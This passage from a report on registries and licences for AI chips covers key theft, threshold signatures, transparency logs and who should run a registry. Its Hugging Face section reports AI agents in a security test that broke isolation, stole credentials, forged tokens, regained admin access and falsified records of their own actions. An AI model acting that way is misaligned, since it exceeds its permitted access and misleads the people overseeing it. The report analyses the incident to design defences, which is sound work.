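or about 1 in 22,000. But this calculation assumes that the blocks fail independently. If they are identical copies, a design error in one is an error in all of them, and having 10,000 adds no protection.

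Petrie therefore suggests mixing several designs on each chip. Some blocks would use different signature methods, and others would use no cryptography. Each block without cryptography would share 10,000 secret bits with the authority, and its nonce would specify which 50 of them a licence must contain. After five years of roughly monthly licences, someone who had kept them all would know at most half the bits and would have to guess about 25 of the 50. That could take 2^25 (about 34 million) attempts, or about a year if the block allowed one attempt per second. Such a block is weak on its own, but it would still work if somebody broke every signature method on the chip.

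### Licences for isolated data centres

Offline licences largely answer the air-gap objection to *One implementation of regulatory GPU restrictions*, because only a small signed file has to enter the isolated network. One reader of that post suggested running a licence server there, and the author added that systems that couldn't accept even a small file might need separate rules.

Nvidia's virtual GPU software, which lets several virtual machines share one GPU, can already be licensed without a live connection to Nvidia. According to Nvidia's *License System User Guide*, a computer on an isolated network can read its licence from a local file, or the customer can run a licence server that has no connection to Nvidia. Administrators download the licences for such a server elsewhere and load them by hand. Since a recent release, the files for these servers have been valid for three years.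 That suits paying customers, but a regulator could hardly wait that long for a withdrawn licence to stop working.

Petrie's firmware design would suit an isolated data centre well. The owner would send the regulator a list of chip numbers, by email if necessary. Because those numbers never change, the data centre could then receive licences without sending out any more data, unless the regulator also wanted attestation reports. The courier who brings the licences could also bring the registry's list of approved models.

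The 2025 design is more awkward because the nonces have to leave the data centre. Petrie puts the output at about 10 kB and acknowledges that it may raise concerns about leaks. At 16 bytes per nonce, a chip with 10,000 blocks would produce 160 kB, and a data centre with 10,000 of these chips would send out 1.6 GB at every renewal. A security officer can't distinguish random numbers from encrypted secrets, so inspecting the files would not rule out a leak.

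One of Petrie's variants might avoid this by building each nonce from the block's identity number and a count of the licences the block has used. An authority that knew both could work out the next nonce itself, so no data would have to leave.

### How long a licence should last

Suppose a licence lasts *L* days and the chip renews it every *R* days. Whenever an outage begins, the chip has at least *L* − *R* days left. If the regulator revokes the licence, an owner who has just renewed can keep running the chip for up to *L* days. With seven-day licences renewed daily, the chip survives an outage of about

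7 − 1 = 6 days,

but a revoked chip may run for up to seven. The table compares this with other schedules.

| Licence lasts | Renewed | Outage the chip is certain to survive | Longest run after revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | Daily | 6 days | 7 days |
| 7 days | Weekly, by courier | None | 7 days |
| 14 days | Weekly, by courier | 7 days | 14 days |
| 30 days | Weekly, by courier | 23 days | 30 days |

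More frequent renewal lets a chip keep running through longer outages without giving a revoked chip any extra time. But the registry must not grant a full seven days at every renewal, because in Petrie's 2025 design each licence adds to the remaining allowance. A chip granted seven days' allowance every day for 30 days would collect 210 days' worth and use 30, leaving 180. The registry should instead grant seven days at first and then one day at each daily renewal. The chip could also limit how much allowance it stores, similar to the hardware-fixed maximum that *Resourced Authority* proposes for each licence.

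In the firmware design, unused licences would accumulate in storage instead. Petrie suggests that regulators issue new licences only after receiving attestation that the chip has used its old ones.

An allowance also limits how much work a chip does, not how long it can keep running. In the 2025 design, the allowance falls only when the chip performs operations, so enough for seven days of continuous work would last 70 days on a chip that was busy a tenth of the time. This may be acceptable if the regulator mainly wants to prevent large training runs. If it wants a dangerous model to stop by a certain date, the chip must count elapsed time as well.

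The six days of protection depend on the power staying on, because in both of Petrie's designs a chip loses its remaining allowance when it shuts down. A chip with the firmware design can restart using an unused licence from storage. A chip with the 2025 design has new nonces after a restart, so it stays off until new licences arrive. A storm that cut both the power and the network would stop the data centre immediately, and under the 2025 design it couldn't restart until someone re-established contact, for example through the emergency satellite link Petrie suggests.

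Long licences cause a different problem when customers share a fixed number of them. A virtual machine that shuts down improperly can hold its licence for seven days, so customers who constantly create and delete machines may run out (Nvidia, 2025). Nvidia advises these customers to shorten the period. A registry that limited how many chips an owner could run at once would have the same problem when chips broke down.

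Designers must also decide what a chip can still do after its licence expires. Ansari describes a proposal from RAND, an American research organisation, under which the chip's performance would fall to 1% of normal. Intel sells Intel On Demand, which similarly unlocks features with a licence. The remaining 1% might help owners test and repair their equipment, but 100,000 chips with expired licences would together match 1,000 licensed ones.

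### Who might try to get around it

A chip's owner has unlimited time with it. An owner with many chips can study some of them and risk breaking a few, while the manufacturer can't change the silicon after the sale. Most commercial security features, including Nvidia's confidential computing, aren't designed to withstand such an owner, and CNAS says these features need hardening before export controls can depend on them.

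How much hardening a chip needs depends on who owns it. Ansari distinguishes commercial companies, well-resourced non-state groups and states. Companies that want to save money or avoid paperwork would mostly look for software bugs. Signed firmware and careful checks at start-up can in principle stop these attacks, and expensive AI chips already have some version of both. Non-state groups in permissive countries could also attack selected chips physically. States have specialised laboratories that could defeat the protection on individual chips, but Ansari considers it economically implausible for even a state to do this to thousands of chips one at a time. The greater danger is that a state secretly alters the design or manufacture of a whole production run.

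Ansari concludes that the protection doesn't have to be perfect. For companies and non-state groups, getting around it should cost more than complying, and if a state attacks its chips, the attack should leave evidence.

The 2025 design mainly defends against a secret project with a budget of about $1 billion that is trying to unlock at least 10,000 chips. That comes to $100,000 per chip, including the chip's price, so the protection would have to be very expensive to defeat. The cost of repeating an attack matters more than the cost of discovering it. A method that cost $100 million to develop and $1,000 to apply to each chip would unlock 10,000 chips for only $11,000 each.

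### Evidence of tampering

One response is to have the chip destroy itself when someone opens it. *Some hard problems with anti tampering and their relevance for GPU off-switches*, a forum post, argues that knowing when to trigger the destruction is harder than destroying the chip. For example, a chip that overheats because the air conditioning has failed might appear to be under attack. If the trigger is too sensitive, owners lose expensive hardware to accidents, and someone could deliberately cause false alarms until owners abandoned the system. A less sensitive trigger gives attackers more chances to experiment.

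Repairs are also difficult. If nobody can open the box, a small fault may mean throwing away the whole unit. If the box opens only with a valid key, a fault in the part that checks the key could lock repairers out. After a suspected attack, it would be safer for the chip to stop and wait for an inspector, who could restore its licence if the alarm was false.

The post says that noticing a break-in is much easier than preventing one. It suggests keeping the GPUs in a guarded data centre, perhaps one that several parties monitor. Thieves might then need months to make stolen chips useful, and the authorities could respond in the meantime. This works only if somebody is watching and the parties have agreed on serious consequences.

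Tamper-evident chips would apply the same idea to hardware that stays with its owner. Seals or built-in sensors would leave a permanent trace of any attack for inspectors to find. CNAS calls this a promising and relatively feasible next step, and considers it sufficient where occasional inspections are possible. Ansari compares it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors look for evidence of violations at nuclear sites but cannot switch the sites off.

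Inspectors wouldn't have to examine every chip. If an owner had tampered with 100 of 10,000 chips, and the seals always showed it, an inspector who examined 300 random chips would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 100.

Such inspections suit cloud companies and states that have agreed to them. They do little against smugglers, whose chips inspectors can't find. Refusing a new licence also won't stop a chip whose owner has already disabled the licence check. To protect against smugglers, the chip itself has to be hard to unlock.

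### Driver, firmware or circuit

A manufacturer can put the licence check in the driver, the chip's firmware or its circuits.

| Place of the check | Chips already sold | What protects the check | Repairing a flaw in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Covered if the owner installs the new driver | Signed drivers, if the chip accepts no others | A new driver |
| Firmware | Covered if the owner installs the update | The chip's verification of its firmware | New firmware |
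| Circuit | Not covered | Thousands of circuits inside the chip | A new chip |

Nvidia's virtual GPU software is an example of licence enforcement in a driver. According to Nvidia, a GPU without a licence starts at full capability, but the software slows it down after 20 minutes and CUDA stops working after 24 hours. This gives paying customers time to fix a problem with their licence. A regulator that distrusted the owner would want the chip to start with no allowance, as in Petrie's designs.

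Firmware is a stronger place for the check because the chip verifies the manufacturer's signature before running it. The chip also has to refuse older firmware that lacks the licence check. Even then, an owner could avoid the check by keeping a signed version that has a serious flaw. The regulator could refuse to license chips with outdated firmware, but this wouldn't affect a chip whose flaw let it run without a licence. Petrie therefore recommends testing firmware independently before release and rewarding researchers who report flaws privately. When he published the firmware design, he estimated that a manufacturer could build a proof of concept in three months and a robust version in six, and have it on chips within a year.

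Circuits are the hardest to alter, for both the owner and the manufacturer. A mistake in a security block could stop lawful chips or let unlawful ones run, and no update could fix it. Ansari discusses a compromise that puts the check in a separate processor, inside a sealed enclosure with the AI chip. One enclosure is easier to harden than thousands of exposed blocks, but it is again a single point of failure. All the chip's traffic would also have to pass through the extra processor, and nobody has published how much that would slow the chip down.

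CNAS estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to build sufficiently secure new chips, and Ansari cites a further four years for them to become widespread. If the work began in January 2027, the first chips would appear between mid-2028 and early 2031 and become widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035.

Until then, most chips would have at best a firmware check, and only if their owners installed it. Petrie suggests requiring the update by law where possible, or making it a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases. But an owner who wants to avoid regulation can give up the warranty, and easier approval gives smugglers no reason to install the update because they don't apply for approval.

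The share of computing power in these older chips would shrink quickly. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued and no chips wore out, those sold before a given date would provide half of the total after ten months and about 6% after 40. But 100,000 unlicensed H100s would still provide as much computing power as before, and developers need less of it each year to reach a given level of capability. A compute registry can record who owns these chips and help inspectors decide where to look, but the chips will run without a licence, so any penalty has to fall on the owner.

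## What if the registry's own keys or records are compromised?

A chip that follows the design above accepts any approval or refusal signed with the registry's key. A thief with a copy of that key could approve any model, even if the chip's nonces and clock worked perfectly. The thief could also sign refusals that stop lawful models. Registry staff might not notice, because the thief could sign approvals on a laptop in another country and send them directly to the operator who wants them.

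If a fire or an attacker destroyed the only copy of the registry's signing key, the registry could sign no new approvals, and chips that require a valid approval would stop running models as their existing approvals expired. Keeping spare copies protects against this but gives thieves more chances to steal the key.

### Misusing a key without taking it

An intruder who can send requests to the signing machine doesn't need a copy of the key. DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority trusted by browsers around the world, kept its keys in a hardware security module (HSM), a device that stores private keys and signs on request without releasing them. The HSM and the eight servers that used it were in a heavily secured room, on a part of the network that couldn't be reached directly from the internet. In the summer of 2011, an intruder got in through other machines. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten,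 Prins and colleagues, 2012), the final report of an investigation by the security company Fox-IT, found that the intruder had compromised all eight servers. The investigators identified 531 false certificates and could not rule out more.

The HSM signed whatever a compromised server sent it, as long as someone had activated the key with a smartcard. DigiNotar had no record of when its staff had activated keys, but logs on some of the servers showed that they were signing revocation lists automatically, which requires an active key. One of those servers ran DigiNotar's root authority, so the intruder may have been able to use the root key. One smartcard was reportedly in a vault the whole time, which would have kept the intruder from using the keys that card activated.

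DigiNotar discovered the break-in on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it knew about, but it missed one for Google's websites. In August somebody used that certificate to impersonate Google to users at about 300,000 IP addresses, 95% of them in Iran. The attack became public on 28 August, when an Iranian user asked on Google's support forum about a warning in the Chrome browser. DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next day, 41 days after discovering the break-in.

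DigiNotar's own logs were little help, because the servers stored them on their own disks and the intruder had tampered with them. A lack of suspicious entries therefore did not rule out misuse. The software may also have been able to issue a false certificate with the same serial number as a genuine one. Since nobody could be sure which certificates were genuine, industry standards required every certificate from the affected authorities to be revoked, and DigiNotar later went bankrupt. *Operation Black Tulip*, an account by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, criticises the company for not reporting the attack immediately to its customers or the government.

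DigiNotar's certificate-status service made the breach worse because, until 1 September, it returned "valid" for any serial number it didn't recognise, which was the standard response at the time. But its log contained an early warning in the first request about the false Google certificate, which arrived on 27 July. Hoogstraaten and colleagues recommend searching such logs for serial numbers that the authority never issued. A registry could likewise search for approvals it never issued if chips reported the digest of their current approval whenever they renewed it.

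### A copied key

A thief who steals a signing key can keep signing after the owner has cleaned up every server. In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, and that investigators link to China, read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce Departments. According to the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, the group had obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign login tokens. The group used it to make tokens that identified it as the users whose email it wanted to read.

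The key should have been useless by then. Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021 but postponed this. The company replaced keys of this type by hand until 2021, when it stopped replacing them altogether after the manual process contributed to a major outage. No automatic alarm warned staff that an old key was still active.

The key should also have worked only for consumer accounts. Microsoft published its consumer and business keys through one service but had not properly updated its software libraries to tell them apart, so its business email system accepted tokens signed with the consumer key. Together, the two mistakes gave the group access to essentially any account on Microsoft's hosted email service.

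The State Department discovered the intrusion through an alert its own staff had written, which relied on a log that Microsoft provided only with a more expensive licence. Microsoft then investigated 46 theories of how the group had obtained the key, but nine months later it still didn't know. It had published a probable explanation in September 2023, told the CSRB in November that the explanation was inaccurate, and corrected it publicly only in March 2024. A registry's recovery plan therefore can't depend on finding out how a thief got the key.

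### AI agents inside Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face while their developer, OpenAI, was testing how well they could exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other, but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them had communicated and about 700 had joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' messages and reasoning, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test would be scored, whereas Hugging Face believed they wanted to steal the test's solutions.

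According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials, and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours over a weekend, they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access in several of Hugging Face's computing clusters. They also used the company's signing material to forge an access token, then used the token to download a private file.

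Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models and said that the company had checked its published software packages and found them clean. The company's later timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), reconstructs about 17,600 actions and lists five datasets as the only customer content the agents accessed. All five appeared to be related to the test.

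The agents probably could have altered some models, though. They had found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts had permission to write to the site, which presumably would have let them replace those users' models. The agents also changed a private source repository and proposed the change for inclusion, but it never reached a release. If a separate registry had held signed digests of the models, anyone could have checked each file after the attack by recomputing its digest, without relying on Hugging Face's reconstruction.

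The agents obtained a signing key inside OpenAI too. It signed administrator tokens for a service that supplied software to the agents' test machines. On 19 July, agents running on a different model in a separate test found key material that the earlier agents had left in storage, and used it to become administrators again. OpenAI notes that the agents didn't need to leave a hidden program on the service, because they could sign new credentials at any time.

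Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the evaluated records contained falsified passages, all small. As at DigiNotar, the lesson is to send logs immediately to a separate system that can add entries but not change them.

The agents attacked Hugging Face because they thought it held information that would help them complete a task. A registry check would be a more direct obstacle, since it could deny an AI system the chips it needs. This inference rests on one incident, in which OpenAI had switched off some of the models' usual safeguards. A registry should still plan for hundreds of cooperating attackers that work through the night, and its most important protections shouldn't rely on staff responding within hours.

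### Limiting what one key can do

A hardware security module (HSM) would protect a registry's key from being copied but, as DigiNotar found, not from being misused, so the HSM also needs rules for when it signs. It could require two officials to sign an entry before it signs the approval, and it could limit the number of approvals per day. It could also count its signatures, using an internal counter that an intruder couldn't turn back even after deleting entries from the server's log. If the registry recorded 5,000 approvals in a month and the counter rose by 5,200, staff would know that 200 signatures were unaccounted for.

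The root keys should stay on computers that never connect to a network. Staff would carry in the file to be signed, check its digest on a separate device, and carry the signature back out. This is too slow for daily approvals, so the root holders would sign a statement that names an online key, what it may sign, and when it expires. If these statements lasted 90 days, a forgotten key would stop working within three months, whereas Microsoft's still worked after seven years. The registry would have to automate and practise replacing online keys, because a missed deadline would stop the chips.

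Giving each batch of chips its own online key would limit the damage from a theft. If five million chips were divided into 50 batches of 100,000, a thief with one key could approve models on only 2% of them. The 50 keys would need to be kept in different HSMs at several sites, since a thief who broke into one shared system could use them all. Each chip would also have to verify that the key was meant for its own batch and for the type of statement it had signed. Microsoft had separate keys for separate purposes, but the software accepting the signatures didn't enforce the separation.

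Two-person approval protects the registry's records. One official enters the digest of Atlas 2, and a second official, working on another computer, takes the digest from the evaluators' signed statement and confirms that it matches. This catches typing errors and stops a single bribed official from registering a false digest. An intruder who controls both computers could still show the officials one digest while submitting another, so each official should sign on a small separate device that shows the digest being signed on its own screen.

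That device should compare the digests automatically. Few people will read all 64 characters, and checking only the first few has the same weakness as shortening the digests in a list of approved models. An attacker needs about 4.3 billion attempts to match the first eight characters, which a modern GPU can make within seconds.

The registry has to be able to withdraw a model's approval faster than it grants one. It could let one official suspend a model for 24 hours and require a second official's agreement to extend the suspension. A false alarm or a corrupt official would then keep a lawful operator from running the model for a day at most.

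### Requiring several key holders

A threshold signature requires a set number of key holders to cooperate, such as three out of five. A thief with two keys can't sign anything, and the registry can keep working if it loses two. The choice of threshold balances theft against loss. Suppose each of the five keys has a 5% chance of theft in a given year, independent of the others. The chance that thieves get at least three is

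10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00116,

or about 0.12%. The first term covers the ten ways to lose exactly three keys, the second the five ways to lose four, and the last the loss of all five. The table also assumes a separate 5% chance that each key is destroyed.

| Signatures required | Chance that thieves can sign | Chance that the registry can't |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 0.00003% |
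| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

Under the same assumptions, the earlier specification, which requires signatures from two of three root holders, has a 0.7% chance of theft. Requiring three of five would make theft about six times less likely.

The simplest way to share signing among several key holders is for each to sign separately and for the chip to count the valid signatures. This works with any signature method, lets everyone see who signed, and suits root files, which change rarely. Another way is to divide one private key into shares, as SecureDNA's keyservers do, and combine the holders' results into a single signature. The chip then verifies one short signature with one public key, but can't identify which holders took part.

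The numbers from the SecureDNA example show how the shares combine. The key was 5, and the first two servers held the shares 6 and 7, from which 2 × 6 − 7 gives the key. Suppose a message corresponds to the number 2 and its signature is 2 raised to the power of the key, 2^5 = 32. The first holder computes 2^6 = 64 and the second computes 2^7 = 128. Anyone can then combine the two results:

64² ÷ 128 = 32.

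The result is the correct signature, although nobody reassembled the key. BLS signatures, named after their inventors' initials, combine in this way, and nobody can work backwards from the numbers used to a share of the key.

All these calculations depend on the keys failing independently. Suppose all five holders use the same model of HSM, and there is a 1% chance in a year that a flaw in it exposes every key. The chance of theft rises to

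0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00116 ≈ 1.1%,

almost ten times the original figure. If only two holders use that model, the flaw gives a thief two keys and the thief still needs one more, so the chance is about 0.26%.

If three of the five key holders are in one country, a single court order or secret government demand could make all three sign. The registry can prevent this by having at most two holders in any country. It can also have at most two who use the same HSM, operating system or cloud provider.

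The holders must also check independently what they are signing. If five servers automatically sign whatever the registry's database contains, an intruder who changes the database will get five valid signatures without stealing a key.

### Logs that expose secret approvals

A transparency log can reveal a false approval that has already been signed, which none of these protections can do. The log is public, and the registry can add entries to it but can't change or remove them without detection. Chips would accept an approval only with proof that it was in the log, so a thief with the signing key would have to publish every false approval before using it.

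The log uses a hash tree like the one described earlier for lists of approved models. A small log works as follows:

1. The registry adds four approvals, *A*, *B*, *C* and *D*. It computes a digest of each, combines the first two into *AB* and the last two into *CD*, and combines those into a single digest, *R*₄. It signs *R*₄ together with the number of entries. This signed summary is called a checkpoint.

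2. To show a chip that approval *C* is in the log, the registry supplies the digests of *D* and *AB*. The chip uses them to recompute *R*₄, just as it would check an entry in a list of approved models. This is a proof of inclusion.

3. The registry adds approvals *E* and *F*. It combines their digests into *EF*, combines *R*₄ with *EF* to get *R*₆, and signs a new checkpoint.

4. To show that it has not changed the first four entries, the registry supplies *EF*. Anyone who kept *R*₄ can combine it with *EF* and check that the result is *R*₆. This is a proof of consistency. If the registry had secretly replaced *A*, the calculation would give a different result.

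These proofs don't stop the registry, or a thief with its keys, from keeping two logs. The public could see a log without the false approval while one data centre received a log that included it, and both would pass every test above. To prevent this, outside organisations called witnesses each remember the last checkpoint they saw and sign the next one only if given proof that the two are consistent. If a chip requires signatures from three of five witnesses, the second log can't get enough of them unless at least one witness signs two conflicting checkpoints.

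Monitors, not witnesses, examine the approvals by reading every new entry. The registry's staff would compare the entries with their own files, and developers would look for approvals under their models' names. Unreleased models are a weak point because the log might show only a digest of the approval mixed with a secret random number. A thief could disguise a false approval as one of these confidential entries, so the registry's staff would have to account for each one.

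Web browsers already depend on public logs. Engineers at Google began developing Certificate Transparency in 2011, after the DigiNotar attack, and Chrome and Safari now reject new public certificates that lack evidence of submission to such logs. In September 2015 Google found in the logs a certificate for google.com that it had not requested. The certificate authority Symantec had issued it and attributed it to internal testing. Google found it within days, whereas nobody had found DigiNotar's fraudulent certificates until users were under attack. The evidence that browsers check is usually a log's signed promise to add the certificate within a day. A chip should instead require proof that a record is already in the log, since a thief who had also stolen the log's key could sign such a promise without ever adding the record.

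Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI requests too demanding for a phone, is closer to a registry check. Apple publishes digests of the servers' software in a log, and the phone sends its data only to servers whose attestation matches a logged version. Researchers can inspect the published software for flaws. But the phone's owner, like a person browsing the web, has no reason to bypass the check.

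Even if a false approval is logged, it works at least until someone notices it. If monitors take six hours to find one and the approval lasts seven days, an uncooperative operator can run the model for most of a week. The registry could give monitors more time by making each approval wait two days before it takes effect. A chip would require proof that the entry was in a checkpoint that witnesses had dated at least two days earlier. The delay would rarely inconvenience developers, who plan releases weeks ahead. A log also can't reveal that a bribed evaluator approved a dangerous model through the proper procedure, because the entry would look like any other.

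### Recovering after a theft

Suppose that at 09:00 on a Monday, a monitor finds an approval that nobody at the registry made. Approvals last seven days, and chips renew them halfway through.

1. Staff disconnect the signing system and save copies of its memory and logs. Chips keep running on their existing approvals, but the first will stop at about 21:00 on Thursday, so the registry has three and a half days to resume signing.

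2. The same day, the registry tells chip owners, developers, manufacturers and other governments what it knows and what it doesn't. It publishes the digests of the false approvals so that hosting companies can stop those models at once.

3. The root holders sign a statement that cancels the stolen key and names a new one, created on equipment that was never connected to the breached network. An operator could keep this statement from a chip and continue to supply approvals signed with the old key, which the chip might accept for up to 90 days. The witnesses therefore stop signing checkpoints made with the old key. If chips require a witnessed checkpoint less than seven days old, the stolen key becomes useless within a week.

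4. Staff rebuild the servers from clean copies and replace every password, token and key that was on the old ones. Hugging Face rebuilt its compromised servers, replaced the affected credentials, and began replacing others as a precaution. The agents who regained control of OpenAI's service on 19 July show what can happen if one working key remains.

5. Staff compare the registry's records with the witnesses' checkpoints and outside copies of the log. Two officials recheck every entry made since the earliest sign of the intrusion. The registry needs to keep its access logs for years to find that date. Microsoft's were normally kept for 30 days, and CSRB heard that the email intrusion may have started before the date Microsoft published.

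6. Before Thursday evening, the registry signs a new list with the new key. Models approved long before the intrusion go back on it first, and the suspect entries stay off until officials have rechecked them.

7. Inspectors visit the owners of chips that used a false approval. Cancelling the approval stops the model but can't undo what it has already done.

The investigators will probably need to run their own AI models. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands, so it used an open-weight model on its own hardware. If a registry's investigators ran a model on chips that need the registry's approval, they could lose access to it when the approvals expired. The registry should therefore store enough approvals for those chips to last through a long investigation.

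If the online key has been destroyed rather than stolen, the root holders only need to name a replacement, and the registry can sign the existing list again. Losing three root keys under a three-of-five threshold would be far worse, because nobody could authorise a new online key and chips with that root built into their silicon would stop for good. A reserve set of five root keys, with different holders, would make this much less likely. If the two sets were independent, the yearly chance of losing both would be about 1 in 750,000, but the chance that thieves could sign with at least one set would double, to 0.23%.

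## Who should run the registry, and under what rules?

A registry can do harm even if nobody steals its signing keys. A minister could order it to refuse chips in an unfriendly country, or a company that ran it could approve its own models faster than a competitor's. Chips would still apply the registry's decisions because the signatures would be genuine. Four kinds of operator seem plausible, and each has different reasons to misuse the registry.

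| Operator | Who could coerce it | What it gains by approving | What it gains by refusing | Who would probably accept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Its home government, and any government whose market it needs | Sales | Weaker rivals and goodwill from officials | Customers with few alternatives |
| Government agency | Its political superiors, and companies that lobby them | Support from industry | Protection from blame if a model does harm | Domestic companies, perhaps allies |
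| Competing certifiers | The governments of the countries they work in, and their largest clients | Fees and repeat business | Protection from lawsuits | Developers, and regulators that supervise the certifiers |
| International body | Its largest members and funders | Members' continued cooperation | Reassurance for members that fear each other | Rival governments that helped write the rules |

A chip maker could start running the registry soonest, because it already issues its chips' identity keys and signs their firmware. But it may know little about who uses the chips. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, a senator asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whether the company could tell if Chinese firms using cloud services in Singapore and Malaysia were on an American trade blacklist. Huang answered, "We don't have a system that enables that to happen," according to Korea JoongAng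 Daily's *Huang confirms Nvidia's 'nonpublic' deal with China*.

Nvidia also answers to two governments with conflicting demands. Huang confirmed at the hearing that Nvidia had made a non-public agreement with China not to transfer certain technology to the United States, as a condition of buying the networking company Mellanox in 2020. The technology remains unidentified. In September 2025, Chinese regulators made a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken competition law and the conditions of that purchase. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that Nvidia said the findings related to its compliance with American export controls. If Nvidia ran a registry and refused a chip on Washington's orders, it could expect similar action from Chinese regulators.

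The White House has influence over the company too. Huang resigned in November 2026, and Nvidia brought him back eleven days later after pressure from the White House, according to dpa-AFX's *NVIDIA-Aktie und die Rückkehr von Jensen Huang* (2026). Huang testified that the vice-president had offered Nvidia's board access to the government, and that the government was ready to give an assurance that his return posed no security risk. He denied that President Trump had made a deal for his return.

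A government agency has legal powers that a company lacks, and courts can review its decisions. But a cautious agency would refuse too many models, because its officials would be blamed for approving a dangerous one, while few people would notice a useful one that never ran. Lobbying pushes agencies toward leniency. The New York Times' *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026) reports that an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that was buying advanced Nvidia chips, moved from the Commerce Department to the Justice Department after a top Nvidia executive contacted Commerce officials. The contact may not have caused the move, but a registry should publish such contacts so that outsiders can judge their influence.

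Competing certifiers would protect developers from a single hostile operator, because a developer refused by one could apply to another. Developers could do the same after a justified refusal, though, and the most lenient certifier would attract the most business. A regulator could prevent this by assigning certifiers at random and fixing the fee whatever the result. Competition also multiplies the targets for attackers. If chips accept an approval from any one of ten certifiers, and each has a 1% chance of a serious breach in a year, the chance of at least one breach is

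1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 9.6%.

If chips require approvals from two certifiers, an attacker has to breach two, and the chance falls to about 0.4%, provided the breaches are independent.

Rival governments would be most likely to accept a registry run by an international body. One forum proposal is for an international chip register run by a non-profit organisation, possibly under a treaty. The buyer would have to confirm every sale, since a seller could otherwise claim to have passed on chips it had kept. Manufacturers would pay a deposit of perhaps 5% of a chip's price, which the organisation would return to the chip's current owner over five years. For a $40,000 chip, that is $2,000, or $400 a year. Honest owners would have a reason to keep their entries up to date, and the organisation would know to look for chips whose deposits went unclaimed. The deposit would not deter a smuggler who could make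 more than $2,000 extra on the chip.

That register would only keep records. An international body that could also stop chips would need much more trust, so governments might prefer to divide the work. They already do this with nuclear material, where countries keep their own records and report to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The chip maker could certify a chip's identity, national agencies could decide on licences and models, and outside organisations could hold some of the signing keys. No single participant could then both make a decision and enforce it on chips. Governments would still have to settle who decides for a chip that an American company designed and a Malaysian data centre bought.

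### Rules that need several governments' consent

*Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes requiring several parties to agree to any change in the rules. Its design, FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), puts each AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a secure processor that can inspect and block whatever enters or leaves the chip. The secure processor's firmware contains the rules, such as a limit on the size of a training run. The processor accepts new firmware only if *k* of *n* authorised parties have signed it, the same threshold principle described earlier for signing keys.

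To stop owners from ignoring new rules, the secure processor would also need a regular licence that specifies the oldest firmware it may run. Petrie and colleagues give three months as an example. The owner could check what the firmware does by compiling it from published source code, and could review any message before it left the data centre.

Requiring more signatures makes it harder to impose a rule but easier to block one. With *n* parties and *k* required signatures, any

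*n* − *k* + 1

parties can block a decision by refusing to sign. If a new rule needs four of five governments, two can block it. That would be harmless for an ordinary law, because the old law would stay in force. But a licence expires, so if the same four signatures are needed to renew it, two governments can stop every chip by doing nothing.

Petrie and colleagues suggest letting chips return permanently to a minimal set of rules, such as one that only limits how many chips can work together. This would prevent a group of governments from forcing ever harsher rules on owners. The approach suits limits on large training runs much better than a model registry, because an owner could switch to the minimal rules to run a withdrawn model on a few chips. Restricting the fallback to times when governments are genuinely deadlocked is difficult, because a chip in an isolated room can't detect whether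 the governments failed to sign or the owner hid their signatures.

Another solution would be to require fewer signatures to renew the existing rules than to change them. For example, any two of five governments could renew the current rules for three months, but changing them would take four. The chips would then stop only if four governments refused to renew. The drawback is that even after four governments had voted to replace the rules, one of them could join the fifth in renewing the old ones to help a friendly operator. This would work as long as the operator kept the new rules from reaching its chips.

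Under FlexHEG, each update may also change the list of authorised parties and the number of votes required, so four governments could remove the fifth. A founding agreement could require all five to consent to such a change, but then any one government could block the removal of a member that had broken the rules.

*Memo* (2024), a short outline of FlexHEG, maintains that checking compliance on the chip would remove the need for any central chip registry. That is true of some rules, such as a fixed limit on operations, which a chip can enforce by keeping its own count. But somebody would still have to issue licences for chips that require them, and keep the list of approved models for chips that run only those. The memo also doesn't cover how to detect secret factories or follow parts between factories. A government worried about chips made without the secure processor would still want a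 record of chips.

### The dispute over the H20

Suspicion of remote control has already affected chip sales. Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China to fit within American export limits. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the chip, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*. A backdoor is a hidden way into a system. The regulator mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, and American AI experts' statements that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reports that the regulator also asked for supporting documents, citing laws on network security, data security and personal information. The regulator's statement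 didn't identify a specific flaw.

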